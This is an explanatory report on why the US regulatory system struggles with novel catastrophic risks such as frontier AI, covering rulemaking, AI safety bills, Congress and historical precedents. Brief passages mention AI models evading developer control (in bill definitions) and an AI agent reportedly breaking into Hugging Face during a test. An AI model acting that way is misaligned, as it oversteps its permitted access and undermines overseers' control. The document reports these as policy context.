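# Structural limits of the US regulatory system in handling new and catastrophic technological risks

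## How the United States makes a binding safety rule

A binding federal safety rule in the United States is usually a regulation, which an agency writes under authority Congress grants by statute and which has the force of law. Congress sets the aim and the limits, the agency fills in the detail, the White House reviews the draft, and courts can strike down the result. Agencies have long regulated cars, air pollution and nuclear reactors this way. The system has more trouble with technologies that change substantially each year and with improbable disasters that have never happened.

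Federal agencies issued 2,441 regulations in 2025, while Congress passed 68 laws, according to *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026), a George Washington University survey. Most regulations are small. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted more than 27,000 rules between January 2013 and January 2025 in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Only 1,177 of them, about 4 percent, were "major", the label for rules with the largest effect on the economy.

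### From statute to enforcement

Congress first delegates power by passing a statute that lets an agency make binding rules on some subject. When an agency uses that power, a federal appeals court wrote in 1987, it "stands in the place of Congress and makes law." *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Congress delegates because agencies employ technical experts who can work out details that Congress cannot, and because Congress can still amend the statute or repeal the rule. Critics object that voters cannot remove the officials who write rules, and that an agency may drift from what Congress meant. Congress can reduce the drift by writing more precise statutes, but this has a serious drawback for fast-moving technology, because only Congress can change the details written into a statute.

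The agency must then follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, whose standard procedure is called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites the legal authority for it. It accepts comments from anyone, typically for at least 30 days. After reading them, it makes any changes it considers justified and publishes a final rule with an explanation and its answers to the comments. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for a major rule. The process could be completed in a few months but often takes years. An agency may skip the proposal and the comments if it finds "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

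An agency sends any "significant" rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, before publishing the proposal and again before publishing the final rule. OIRA's staff check that the rule fits the President's policies, circulate it to other agencies and, for the most costly rules, review the agency's cost-benefit analysis. Independent agencies, whose heads Congress tried to protect from dismissal, were exempt from this review until February 2025, when President Trump ordered them to submit their drafts too. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

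OIRA mostly reviews what agencies choose to send it. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, sees this as a serious gap because no one applies the same analysis to an agency's decision not to act, which is often the most important decision for rare, catastrophic risks.

Once the rule is final, people it harms can usually sue. A judge may strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, went beyond its statute, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. A judge may also order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of the law, as Dobkin and colleagues note. Congress can also cancel a rule by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act, which provides fast-track procedures that are especially helpful in the Senate, or forbid the agency to spend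 money on the rule.

A rule that survives all this still needs officials to enforce it, which means inspectors, lawyers and a budget every year.

### Statutes, regulations, orders and agreements

A regulation is not the only instrument open to a government that worries about a dangerous technology.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Everyone it covers, officials included | Congress, by a new statute; courts, if it violates the Constitution |
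| Regulation | An agency, under power from a statute | Everyone it covers, as a statute would | The agency, by a new rulemaking; Congress; courts |
| Executive order | The President | Mainly federal officials | Any later President; courts; Congress, if the order rests on power that Congress delegated |
| Voluntary agreement | The companies and officials who sign it | Nobody, in law | Any signatory, by walking away |

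The instruments differ most in how long they last. To repeal a regulation, an agency must go through notice and comment again, so a new administration cannot simply revoke it. That protection weakened slightly in October 2025, when OIRA's acting head encouraged agencies to use the good-cause exception to repeal rules they considered "facially unlawful" and promised to review such repeals within 14 days.

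A President can issue an executive order quickly, and a valid order has the force of law. But a later President can generally revoke it just as quickly, which is why the Congressional Research Service, in *Executive Orders*, calls such orders potentially "impermanent". Congress can override an order that rests on delegated power, but it cannot directly revoke one that rests on powers the Constitution gives to the President alone, according to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*. A President usually needs authority from a statute to bind private companies or individuals. Immigration law, for instance, lets him suspend the entry of foreigners whose arrival he finds harmful to the country.

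The main current example of a voluntary agreement is an accord that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that it is not legally enforceable, though its text leaves room for turning the promises into law later.

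Companies can show real restraint voluntarily. The day before the signing, OpenAI said it was holding back a model, Astra 6.1, that had failed to meet safety standards in the company's own tests. But OpenAI also decided what to do about the result, and if it had released the model anyway, the accord would have given no official the power to object.

### What counts as catastrophic

Writers use "catastrophic risk" for risks on two very different scales. Livermore uses it for risks that "threaten the continued viability of the national community", and lists pandemics, environmental crises, asteroids, weapons of mass destruction and advanced technologies such as AI and bioengineering as possible sources.

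Recent AI bills set the bar far lower. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat, released a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a frontier model, roughly one of the most capable AI models, and by one of these routes:

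- the model gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Lawful federal government activity does not count. In July Obernolte followed with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that keeps both numbers but requires the harm to arise from a "single incident". A model that stole small amounts from a million people in separate thefts might therefore fall outside the definition. The bill also excludes falls in share prices, which could otherwise exceed $1 billion within hours.

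The argument depends on which scale of harm is used. Harm just above the bills' threshold could happen several times in a decade and leave a record for officials to study, whereas a catastrophe in Livermore's sense might happen once, with no later chance to apply the lesson.

### Fast change and missing disasters

The first difficulty is the pacing problem, in which a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The House draft and the FRONTIER Act both contain a likely example. Each identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act would let the responsible official raise that threshold by regulation, but not lower it. If developers learned to achieve the same dangerous capability with less computing power, their models would fall outside the definition until Congress amended the statute.

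The British historian of science David Collingridge described a related problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, he argued, nobody can predict its social consequences, and by the time the bad ones appear, the technology is so much a part of the economy that controlling it is extremely difficult, expensive and slow. The essay *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats this dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing problem, with more weight on social causes and a hint that the answer is to control technologies in advance. The two problems overlap but call for different remedies. A faster Congress would narrow the pacing gap, but it would not help at Collingridge's early stage, when the knowledge needed to write a good law does not yet exist.

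*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds the dilemma less binding in practice than it sounds. Control has gone well where a new technology did harm in a familiar way. For example, nobody had to understand a new engine in detail to know what its exhaust would do. Regulators still tended to act late. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators made manufacturers clean them up. The harder cases the article lists include newly discovered ways of doing harm, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an invention, and capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI arguably fits all three descriptions.

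The same article adds that catching up late counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. A catastrophe in Livermore's sense fails that condition almost by definition.

The other difficulty is that improbable disasters leave little to learn from. If a type of accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any given year, the odds are about 95 percent that fifty years will pass without one. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, the odds are better than 99.9 percent. An observer who sees fifty years without an accident therefore has almost no way of knowing which of the two risks is the real one, even though one is a hundred times the other.

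The United States has had one large-scale failure of a commercial nuclear reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and experts project no deaths from it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civilian nuclear power as a success, for reasons that have little to do with learning from disasters. Engineers built in several layers of protection so that one failure would not lead to another. The danger was concentrated in a small number of plants with competent operators, and smaller failures supplied some of the evidence that large ones would have. But that experience accumulates only while designs stay much the same, because a major innovation changes how a system can fail. A reactor design may stay in service for decades, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months, which leaves much less time to learn from small failures.

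### A rule to follow along the path

An example rule can show how this process applies to a current problem. The rule would require developers of the most capable AI models to test them for named catastrophic capabilities before release, and it would allow the government to stop a release.

Lawmakers are already considering federal safety rules for AI models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements, through notice and comment, for developers' plans to assess and manage catastrophic risk. Developers would have to publish their risk assessments by the day they released a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the Attorney General could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the reporting rules. Senate negotiators have worked on a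 draft that would also let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic has circulated a bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. None of these proposals is law. Control of Congress and the White House will be split between the parties from January 2027, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any AI statute uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

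To take effect and stay in effect, the example rule has to get through these steps:

1. Someone in government notices the danger before it has done harm, and gets others to take it seriously.
2. Congress passes a statute that lets an agency demand tests and stop a release.
3. If Congress does not, an agency finds the power in an older law, where the major questions doctrine may require clearer authorization than old laws contain, or the President acts alone by order or agreement.
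4. The agency shows that the benefits justify the costs, without knowing how likely the disaster is, and OIRA accepts the analysis.
5. The agency finishes the rulemaking before the models it had in mind are obsolete.
6. Government lawyers defend the rule in court.
7. The agency hires people who can judge the tests, and its leaders are willing to act on what they find.
8. Congress or the courts settle how the rule fits with state laws on the same subject.
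9. Somebody revises the rule as the technology changes.

Most of the obstacles on this list were created deliberately to protect against arbitrary power, so anyone who wants to remove one also has to consider what protection would be lost. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress imposed procedures on agencies because it had given them so much power. According to GAO, public comment can improve the quality of rules, help ensure fair treatment for the people they affect, and make agencies accountable. Even Livermore, who thinks OIRA's review is badly designed for catastrophes, considers it well suited to restraining an overactive agency.

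The power to stop a release is a good test of how much such protections are worth. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon, and in June the government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reported. Whether or not those decisions were right, a developer in that position would want to see the evidence and argue its case before a judge. Anthropic's draft bill would bar every department except Commerce from seeking a suspension. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary more discretion, but he would have to set out in writing the facts behind a final order and the conditions for lifting it. Because an emergency may not leave time for that, the bill would also allow a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary basis and binds the developer as soon as officials serve it.

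## Noticing a risk that has not yet caused harm

The example rule begins with an official who thinks untested AI models are dangerous enough to need a rule, although no model has yet caused a catastrophe. The official then has to persuade an agency to spend money and staff time on that danger instead of on something that is already hurting people.

### How a problem reaches an agency

Agencies choose relatively few of their own projects. About a third of regulations exist because Congress explicitly required them, and most of the rest are routine updates of older rules, according to *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022). Presidents push a few politically prominent rules. A 1993 executive order requires agencies to hold annual planning meetings and report their plans to OIRA, but Phillips-Robins finds that it has little practical effect. Lawsuits, lobbying,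 congressional hearings and the news place demands on the remaining time.

Livermore sees a gap in OIRA's review, which usually leads to small revisions without anyone asking whether a rule on some other subject would have done more good. In court, a plaintiff generally cannot win by showing that the agency should have worked on something more important. Judges can order an agency to end an unreasonable delay, but Livermore considers this power almost useless because plaintiffs have to prove so much. So an agency must justify a new rule to the public, the White House and perhaps a court, but it usually doesn't have to explain why it hasn't written one.

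This imbalance would matter less if agencies were naturally overactive. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that agency heads seek ever larger budgets and mandates. If he was right, agencies will find the hazards on their own, and the White House only has to cut back excessive regulation. Livermore calls this picture a caricature because an agency head's pay does not rise with the agency's budget, expansion attracts hostile oversight, and some appointees want to shrink the agency they run. He accepts that agencies sometimes do too much, but argues that they are especially likely to do too little about catastrophic risks.

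Part of the reason is that often no agency is clearly responsible for these risks. Before Covid-19, public health experts knew that a severe pandemic was possible, and earlier coronavirus outbreaks had come close to causing one. But no single agency had a clear duty to prepare, and Livermore thinks this probably contributed to the chaotic American response. He wrote in 2022 that authority over advanced AI was so unclear that it was hard to name even a default agency. The government can now look for dangerous capabilities through one body, CAISI, but CAISI depends on developers agreeing to have their models tested.

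### Why voters and politicians look away

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, gave an early systematic account of this neglect in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He blamed culture, psychology and economics. People reason badly about very small probabilities. Protection against a global disaster also benefits even countries that pay nothing for it, so each government has a reason to let others pay.

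Elections make this worse. Livermore gives the example of an asteroid strike with a one-in-a-million chance each year. Over 50,000 years the chance is about 5 percent, but over one presidential term it is only 1 in 250,000. Most of the people who would benefit from precautions cannot vote because they are foreigners or not yet born. The argument about time fits asteroids better than AI, however, because many people who worry about AI expect the danger within years.

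In "The Tragedy of the Uncommons" (2016), Duke University law professor Jonathan Wiener describes three obstacles to preventing the rarest disasters. First, people judge danger by the examples they can remember, and they have no memory of disasters this rare. Second, their concern doesn't grow with the number of victims, so the prospect of a billion deaths may move them less than a photograph of one child. Third, companies usually take care partly because they will have to pay for the harm they cause, but that threat weakens if the harm would bankrupt the company many times over or destroy the courts. That is a reason to check a dangerous product before release, as the example rule would.

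There is little direct evidence from officials. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in the US Congress, the British government, international bodies, companies and civil society. Several said governments would not build better systems until a disaster of some size occurred. Nathan and Hyams found interviewees through trusted contacts and referrals, so the study shows that some insiders hold this view but not how common it is.

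People also tend to overestimate dangers that are vivid or dreadful, as Livermore acknowledges, and films make some catastrophes very vivid. AI may be an example. Members of Congress drafted the FRONTIER Act and competing bills before any AI disaster on Livermore's scale, which is hard to explain if people simply neglect such risks. But congressional attention could fade after an election, and Congress has not yet given any agency a legal duty to keep monitoring the risk.

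### The government's means of looking ahead

Congress once had its own office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), created in 1972 to give early warning of the effects of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board, and its reports set out policy options without choosing among them. OTA could study disasters that had never happened. In 1993, for example, it estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores released upwind of Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people.

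A new Republican majority in Congress ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, when the office cost about $22 million a year. Critics said that it duplicated other offices' work and took too long to be useful to legislators, and some Republicans thought it was biased. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has since taken over part of OTA's job, running a pilot technology assessment in 2002 and setting up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. But GAO mostly studies what committees request or statutes require, and a committee is unlikely to ask about a danger it hasn't noticed. OTA had much the same weakness, because most of its studies also began with a committee's request.

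Congress tried a broader approach in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *To establish an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk* (2022), would have created an interagency committee. The version in the U.S. Code instead requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment with more than a dozen other departments and agencies. The assessment covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", a far higher threshold than the 50 casualties in recent AI bills.

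Homeland Security gave the assessment to a research center that the nonprofit research organization RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) uses searches of research databases to summarize the literature on six dangers. This method left out classified intelligence and would also have missed any AI test results that developers had not published.

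| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcano eruption | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear evidence that eruptions occur; limited knowledge of timing and global effects |
| Climate change | Less than 1 percent for warming above 4°C | Robust near-term forecasts; more doubt about later decades |
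| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 percent | Direct effects well understood; indirect effects less so |
| Severe pandemic | Natural pandemics expected to increase | Strong for natural outbreaks; weak for laboratory accidents and engineered germs |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modeling |

Willis and colleagues judged that overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. The most certain frequency estimates in the table are for asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, which regulation cannot prevent. Regulation could affect the risk from AI, but they were too uncertain to say with any confidence how much that risk was changing. Congress had asked for expert estimates of the total risk over 30 years, but the assessment includes a section on why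 it does not focus on probabilities.

Willis and colleagues advise governments to plan for catastrophic risks once assessments have adequate evidence behind them. A government that followed only that advice would put off planning for AI, where the evidence is among the weakest. They also recommend more federal research, as well as planning methods that can handle uncertainty that research will not resolve.

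The assessment was due in December 2023 but came out about ten months late, at the end of October 2024, according to Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*. Pielke welcomed it as an excellent starting point. The next one is not due until December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for volcanoes, but a 2024 judgment about AI describes models that developers have since replaced several times.

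The Act also requires Homeland Security to supplement federal emergency plans with a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe. Under the U.S. Code, FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year after it is added, and the department must report to Congress within a year after the exercise. But the Act sets no deadline for adding the strategy, so if nobody writes it, the later deadlines never start. Homeland Security does not appear to have published the strategy or the results of an exercise. The Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

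FEMA's future is uncertain too. In May 2026, a council appointed by President Trump proposed a leaner agency and more responsibility for the states, according to CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*. Trump called for a National Risk Register in a March 2025 executive order, according to NHMA's *Agency and White House Updates*. A register could keep catastrophic risks in view between assessments if officials included those risks and updated the register often.

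### Why asteroids were easier

The government did start looking for dangerous asteroids before a disaster. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find, within ten years, 90 percent of near-Earth objects more than a kilometer across. NASA announced in 2011 that it had found about 93 percent of the estimated total. In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90 percent of objects at least 140 meters across by the end of 2020. NASA had found only about 40 percent by then. It had told Congress in 2007 that its budget could not cover the search. It has since committed to launching a space telescope to find these objects by 2028.

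NASA has also tested a defense. In September 2022 it crashed its DART spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos and changed the asteroid's orbit.

Several things made the asteroid risk easier to address. Craters and telescope observations show roughly how often large objects hit the Earth. Astronomers can estimate how many exist, so Congress could require NASA to find a set percentage of them and check its progress. An asteroid's orbit also changes little from year to year, so a survey stays useful. NASA was the obvious agency for the job, and no company stood to lose money from the search. Even so, the search for asteroids at least 140 meters wide fell far behind because the mandate came without the money to carry it out.

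AI has almost none of these advantages. Nobody knows how many dangerous capabilities a model has, so nobody can say what share of them testers have found, and a new model may have capabilities its predecessor lacked. The companies that would pay for tests and delays also have a large stake in how much the law requires. Congress could still copy one part of the asteroid mandate by making a specific agency responsible for looking and requiring it to report what it finds.

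### Reforms that need no new regulatory powers

Livermore proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review, which a President could start by executive order. OIRA would convene a working group, and each agency would submit a preliminary plan for examining catastrophic risks within its mandate. After public comment, the group would recommend new rules or legislation within 300 days of the order.

OIRA has taken the initiative before. Under President George W. Bush, it sent agencies about a dozen public "prompt letters" asking them to act on particular problems. In one, it urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with trans fat labels on food. Under President Obama, OIRA led a "regulatory lookback" in which agencies reviewed their existing rules and found several hundred possible reforms, with promised savings of billions of dollars. Livermore concedes that it is hard to know whether either effort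 was a good use of agencies' time, since their staff might have done something better with it.

These precedents show that OIRA can influence what agencies work on, but they support only part of his proposal. The trans fat letter concerned a known harm, and the lookback was a review of existing rules. Neither required OIRA to find a danger with no record of harm and no responsible agency.

For the example rule, a 300-day review could still be valuable. It could identify the agency best placed to act and give Congress a list of the powers that agency lacks. It could not require a developer to test a model or delay a release. It would also need funding, because OIRA is already short of staff and Livermore warns that simply adding another task would probably fail.

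The law professor Richard Murphy supports the proposal in a review for Jotwell, despite his doubts about cost-benefit analysis. He suggests that the best precautions may be so clearly worthwhile that disputes over how to value a catastrophe won't matter. That seems plausible for a telescope survey but is less convincing for stopping the release of a valuable AI model, where the cost could be large and the benefit depends on an unknown probability.

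Phillips-Robins would have the President require an annual report from each agency with a relevant catastrophic risk. The agency would estimate the probability and size of the danger, state its uncertainty, and propose a response. Under accompanying principles, agencies should not dismiss a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. This addresses Livermore's complaint, because an agency would have to put its inaction in writing, where Congress and the public could question it. But the reports could become a formality, as Phillips-Robins says the existing planning requirements have. He also counts only threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people, so an agency could leave out many of the AI harms that the FRONTIER Act covers.

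Reviving OTA would help Congress more than the agencies. Congress never repealed the office's statute, so it could reopen OTA simply by funding it. A House committee approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law did not include the money. A revived office could help members decide which AI capabilities a statute should name and what tests could detect them. Because it would answer to Congress, a new President could not close it, though he could end either of the executive branch reviews. Its budget would again be its weak point, because Congress would have to renew it every year.

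## Getting a law through Congress

Members of Congress who take a danger seriously still have to pass a bill to address it, and few bills become law. The House numbers bills in the order members introduce them, and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, is H.R. 9925. Representatives had therefore introduced almost 10,000 bills in under 19 months, while Congress passed only 68 laws in 2025.

### Where a bill can die

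The Speaker of the House sends each new bill to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject. A committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and then a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills fail because no chair schedules a markup.

Sponsors influence which committee receives a bill by choosing which agency it relies on. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and is before the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act relies on the Commerce Department and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Sponsors of the example rule could name a different agency to seek a friendlier committee chair, but that is a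 poor way to choose a regulator.

A bill that leaves committee needs time on the floor, and in the House the majority's leaders control the schedule. In September 2026 Democratic Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 colleagues asked Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, because they could not schedule a vote themselves. Time is even scarcer in the Senate, where members can keep debating a bill unless 60 of the 100 vote for cloture, which limits further debate to 30 hours. Senators must also wait a day before a cloture vote. The majority leader may need cloture twice, first to take up the bill and then to pass it, so one contested bill can occupy the Senate for a week or more.

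A bill can pass the House almost unanimously and still fall short of the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerns who pays for the grid upgrades that data centers need. Senate Democrats then blocked it, even though the vote was 57–43 in its favor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

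The two chambers must also pass identical text. The President can then veto the bill, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Congress has overridden about 7 percent of vetoes in which the President returned the bill to it.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House from January 2027. If every member votes and every Democrat supports the example rule, the arithmetic looks like this:

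| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Overcoming a presidential veto is the hardest step. If President Trump supported the rule, its sponsors could probably find the four Republican senators they need to reach 60 votes. If he opposed it, they would need eleven to override his veto in the Senate. A Senate majority could abolish the 60-vote requirement, but he could still veto the bill. The requirement would matter more in a later Congress whose majority shared the President's party but held fewer than 60 Senate seats.

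Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. However, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Trump might find it easier to sign a bill that wrote existing practice into law than one that created a powerful new regulator.

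Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats look for overlap with the legislative framework the White House published in March. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the framework's subjects as child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI. Catastrophic risk is not on that list, so finding overlap would probably mean combining the example rule with things Trump wants in a larger package. That would also involve more committees.

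### The federal AI bills of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill, but the Senate rejected it in its most lopsided vote on AI regulation. The bill was going through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the 60-vote requirement but excludes "extraneous matter", roughly anything without a real effect on federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal funding. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* describes how he first proposed to shut states that regulated AI out of a $42 billion broadband fund, then narrowed the penalty to a $500 million AI fund.

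The Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt an amendment from Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Marsha Blackburn striking the moratorium (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). The vote took place on July 1, during a 27-hour series of votes on amendments (Inside Privacy, *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*). The count exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz himself voted to strike it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. The vote is also weak evidence of support for a federal safety law, since a senator could want states to keep their powers and still oppose a new federal regulator. The example rule would also be hard to pass through reconciliation, because tests and stop orders have little effect on the budget.

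In autumn 2025, Republican leaders tried to add a provision preempting state AI laws to the annual defense bill. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

The next large attempt was the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But the draft had little support from either party's leaders. A House Democratic commission on AI rejected it the same day, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Unions, civil liberties groups and AI safety groups attacked its three-year limit on state laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted preemption but said he would look to the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for AI legislation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to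 regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

The draft's breadth was another problem. It ran to 269 pages and covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula and job training as well as frontier models, so as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the sponsors broke most of it into 11 bills, which the House Science Committee approved in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process."

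The safety rules went into the separate FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Splitting the draft let the easier subjects advance, but it left safety, the hardest subject, in a separate committee without popular provisions that could help it pass.

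Events outside Congress added pressure but did not change the schedule much. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Democratic Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by seeking to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act and to have the bill marked up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a recombined package in December.

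Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led separate talks in the Senate. Cruz had canceled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he said his committee might hold one, but the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests, Stan reported. The Republicans then lost control of the schedule in the November election. Cantwell is expected to chair the Commerce Committee from January, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026).

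After the election, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep stricter laws. The change addressed the main Democratic objection, but Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. On November 19, the day Trahan published her summary, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal safety requirements and allow emergency orders against dangerous models. Beyer said they were still taking advice from experts and working with the relevant committees, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office.

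Draft text followed on December 2, Targeted News Service reported. The next day, Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three current bills, and it is the only bipartisan one, with a single Republican sponsor. They also point out that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would begin around the end of 2028, weeks before the next President takes office.

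AP reported that as of December 4 there was still no clear consensus on which ideas belonged in a final bill. If a bill has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, it dies, and its sponsors must start again with a new number and a new committee referral.

### Does Congress act only after disasters?

Liccardo argues that Congress made the same mistake with AI as with social media by waiting for documented harm. Many people believe Congress generally waits for such harm, and the history supports part of that claim.

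The drug law of 1938 is the best example of a disaster getting a stalled bill through Congress. Reformers had been trying since 1933 to replace a weak law from 1906. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, that it had made with the poisonous solvent diethylene glycol. No federal law required the company to test the mixture for toxicity, and it hadn't. Over 100 patients died, many of them children. Officials could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it didn't. The deaths led Congress to pass the reformers' bill in June 1938 and to add a requirement that companies submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Congress could act within months partly because reformers had already spent years on the bill.

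Aviation took longer, and Congress created an independent agency only after three collisions. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon on June 30, 1956, killing all 128 people aboard. Congress responded in 1957 with a modest law that set up a temporary board to modernize air traffic control. Military jets then hit two more airliners, one in April 1958 and one in May. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for an independent aviation agency the day after the May collision, and President Eisenhower signed it in August.

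The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the best evidence that Congress can regulate a dangerous technology before an accident. It put nuclear materials and reactors under a civilian commission before anyone had built a commercial reactor. But it is an imperfect example, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki a year earlier had already shown members the danger, and no private nuclear industry existed to object. When Congress opened the field to private companies in 1954, it required licenses for reactors. Companies had a reason to accept them because the 1946 act had barred private ownership altogether.

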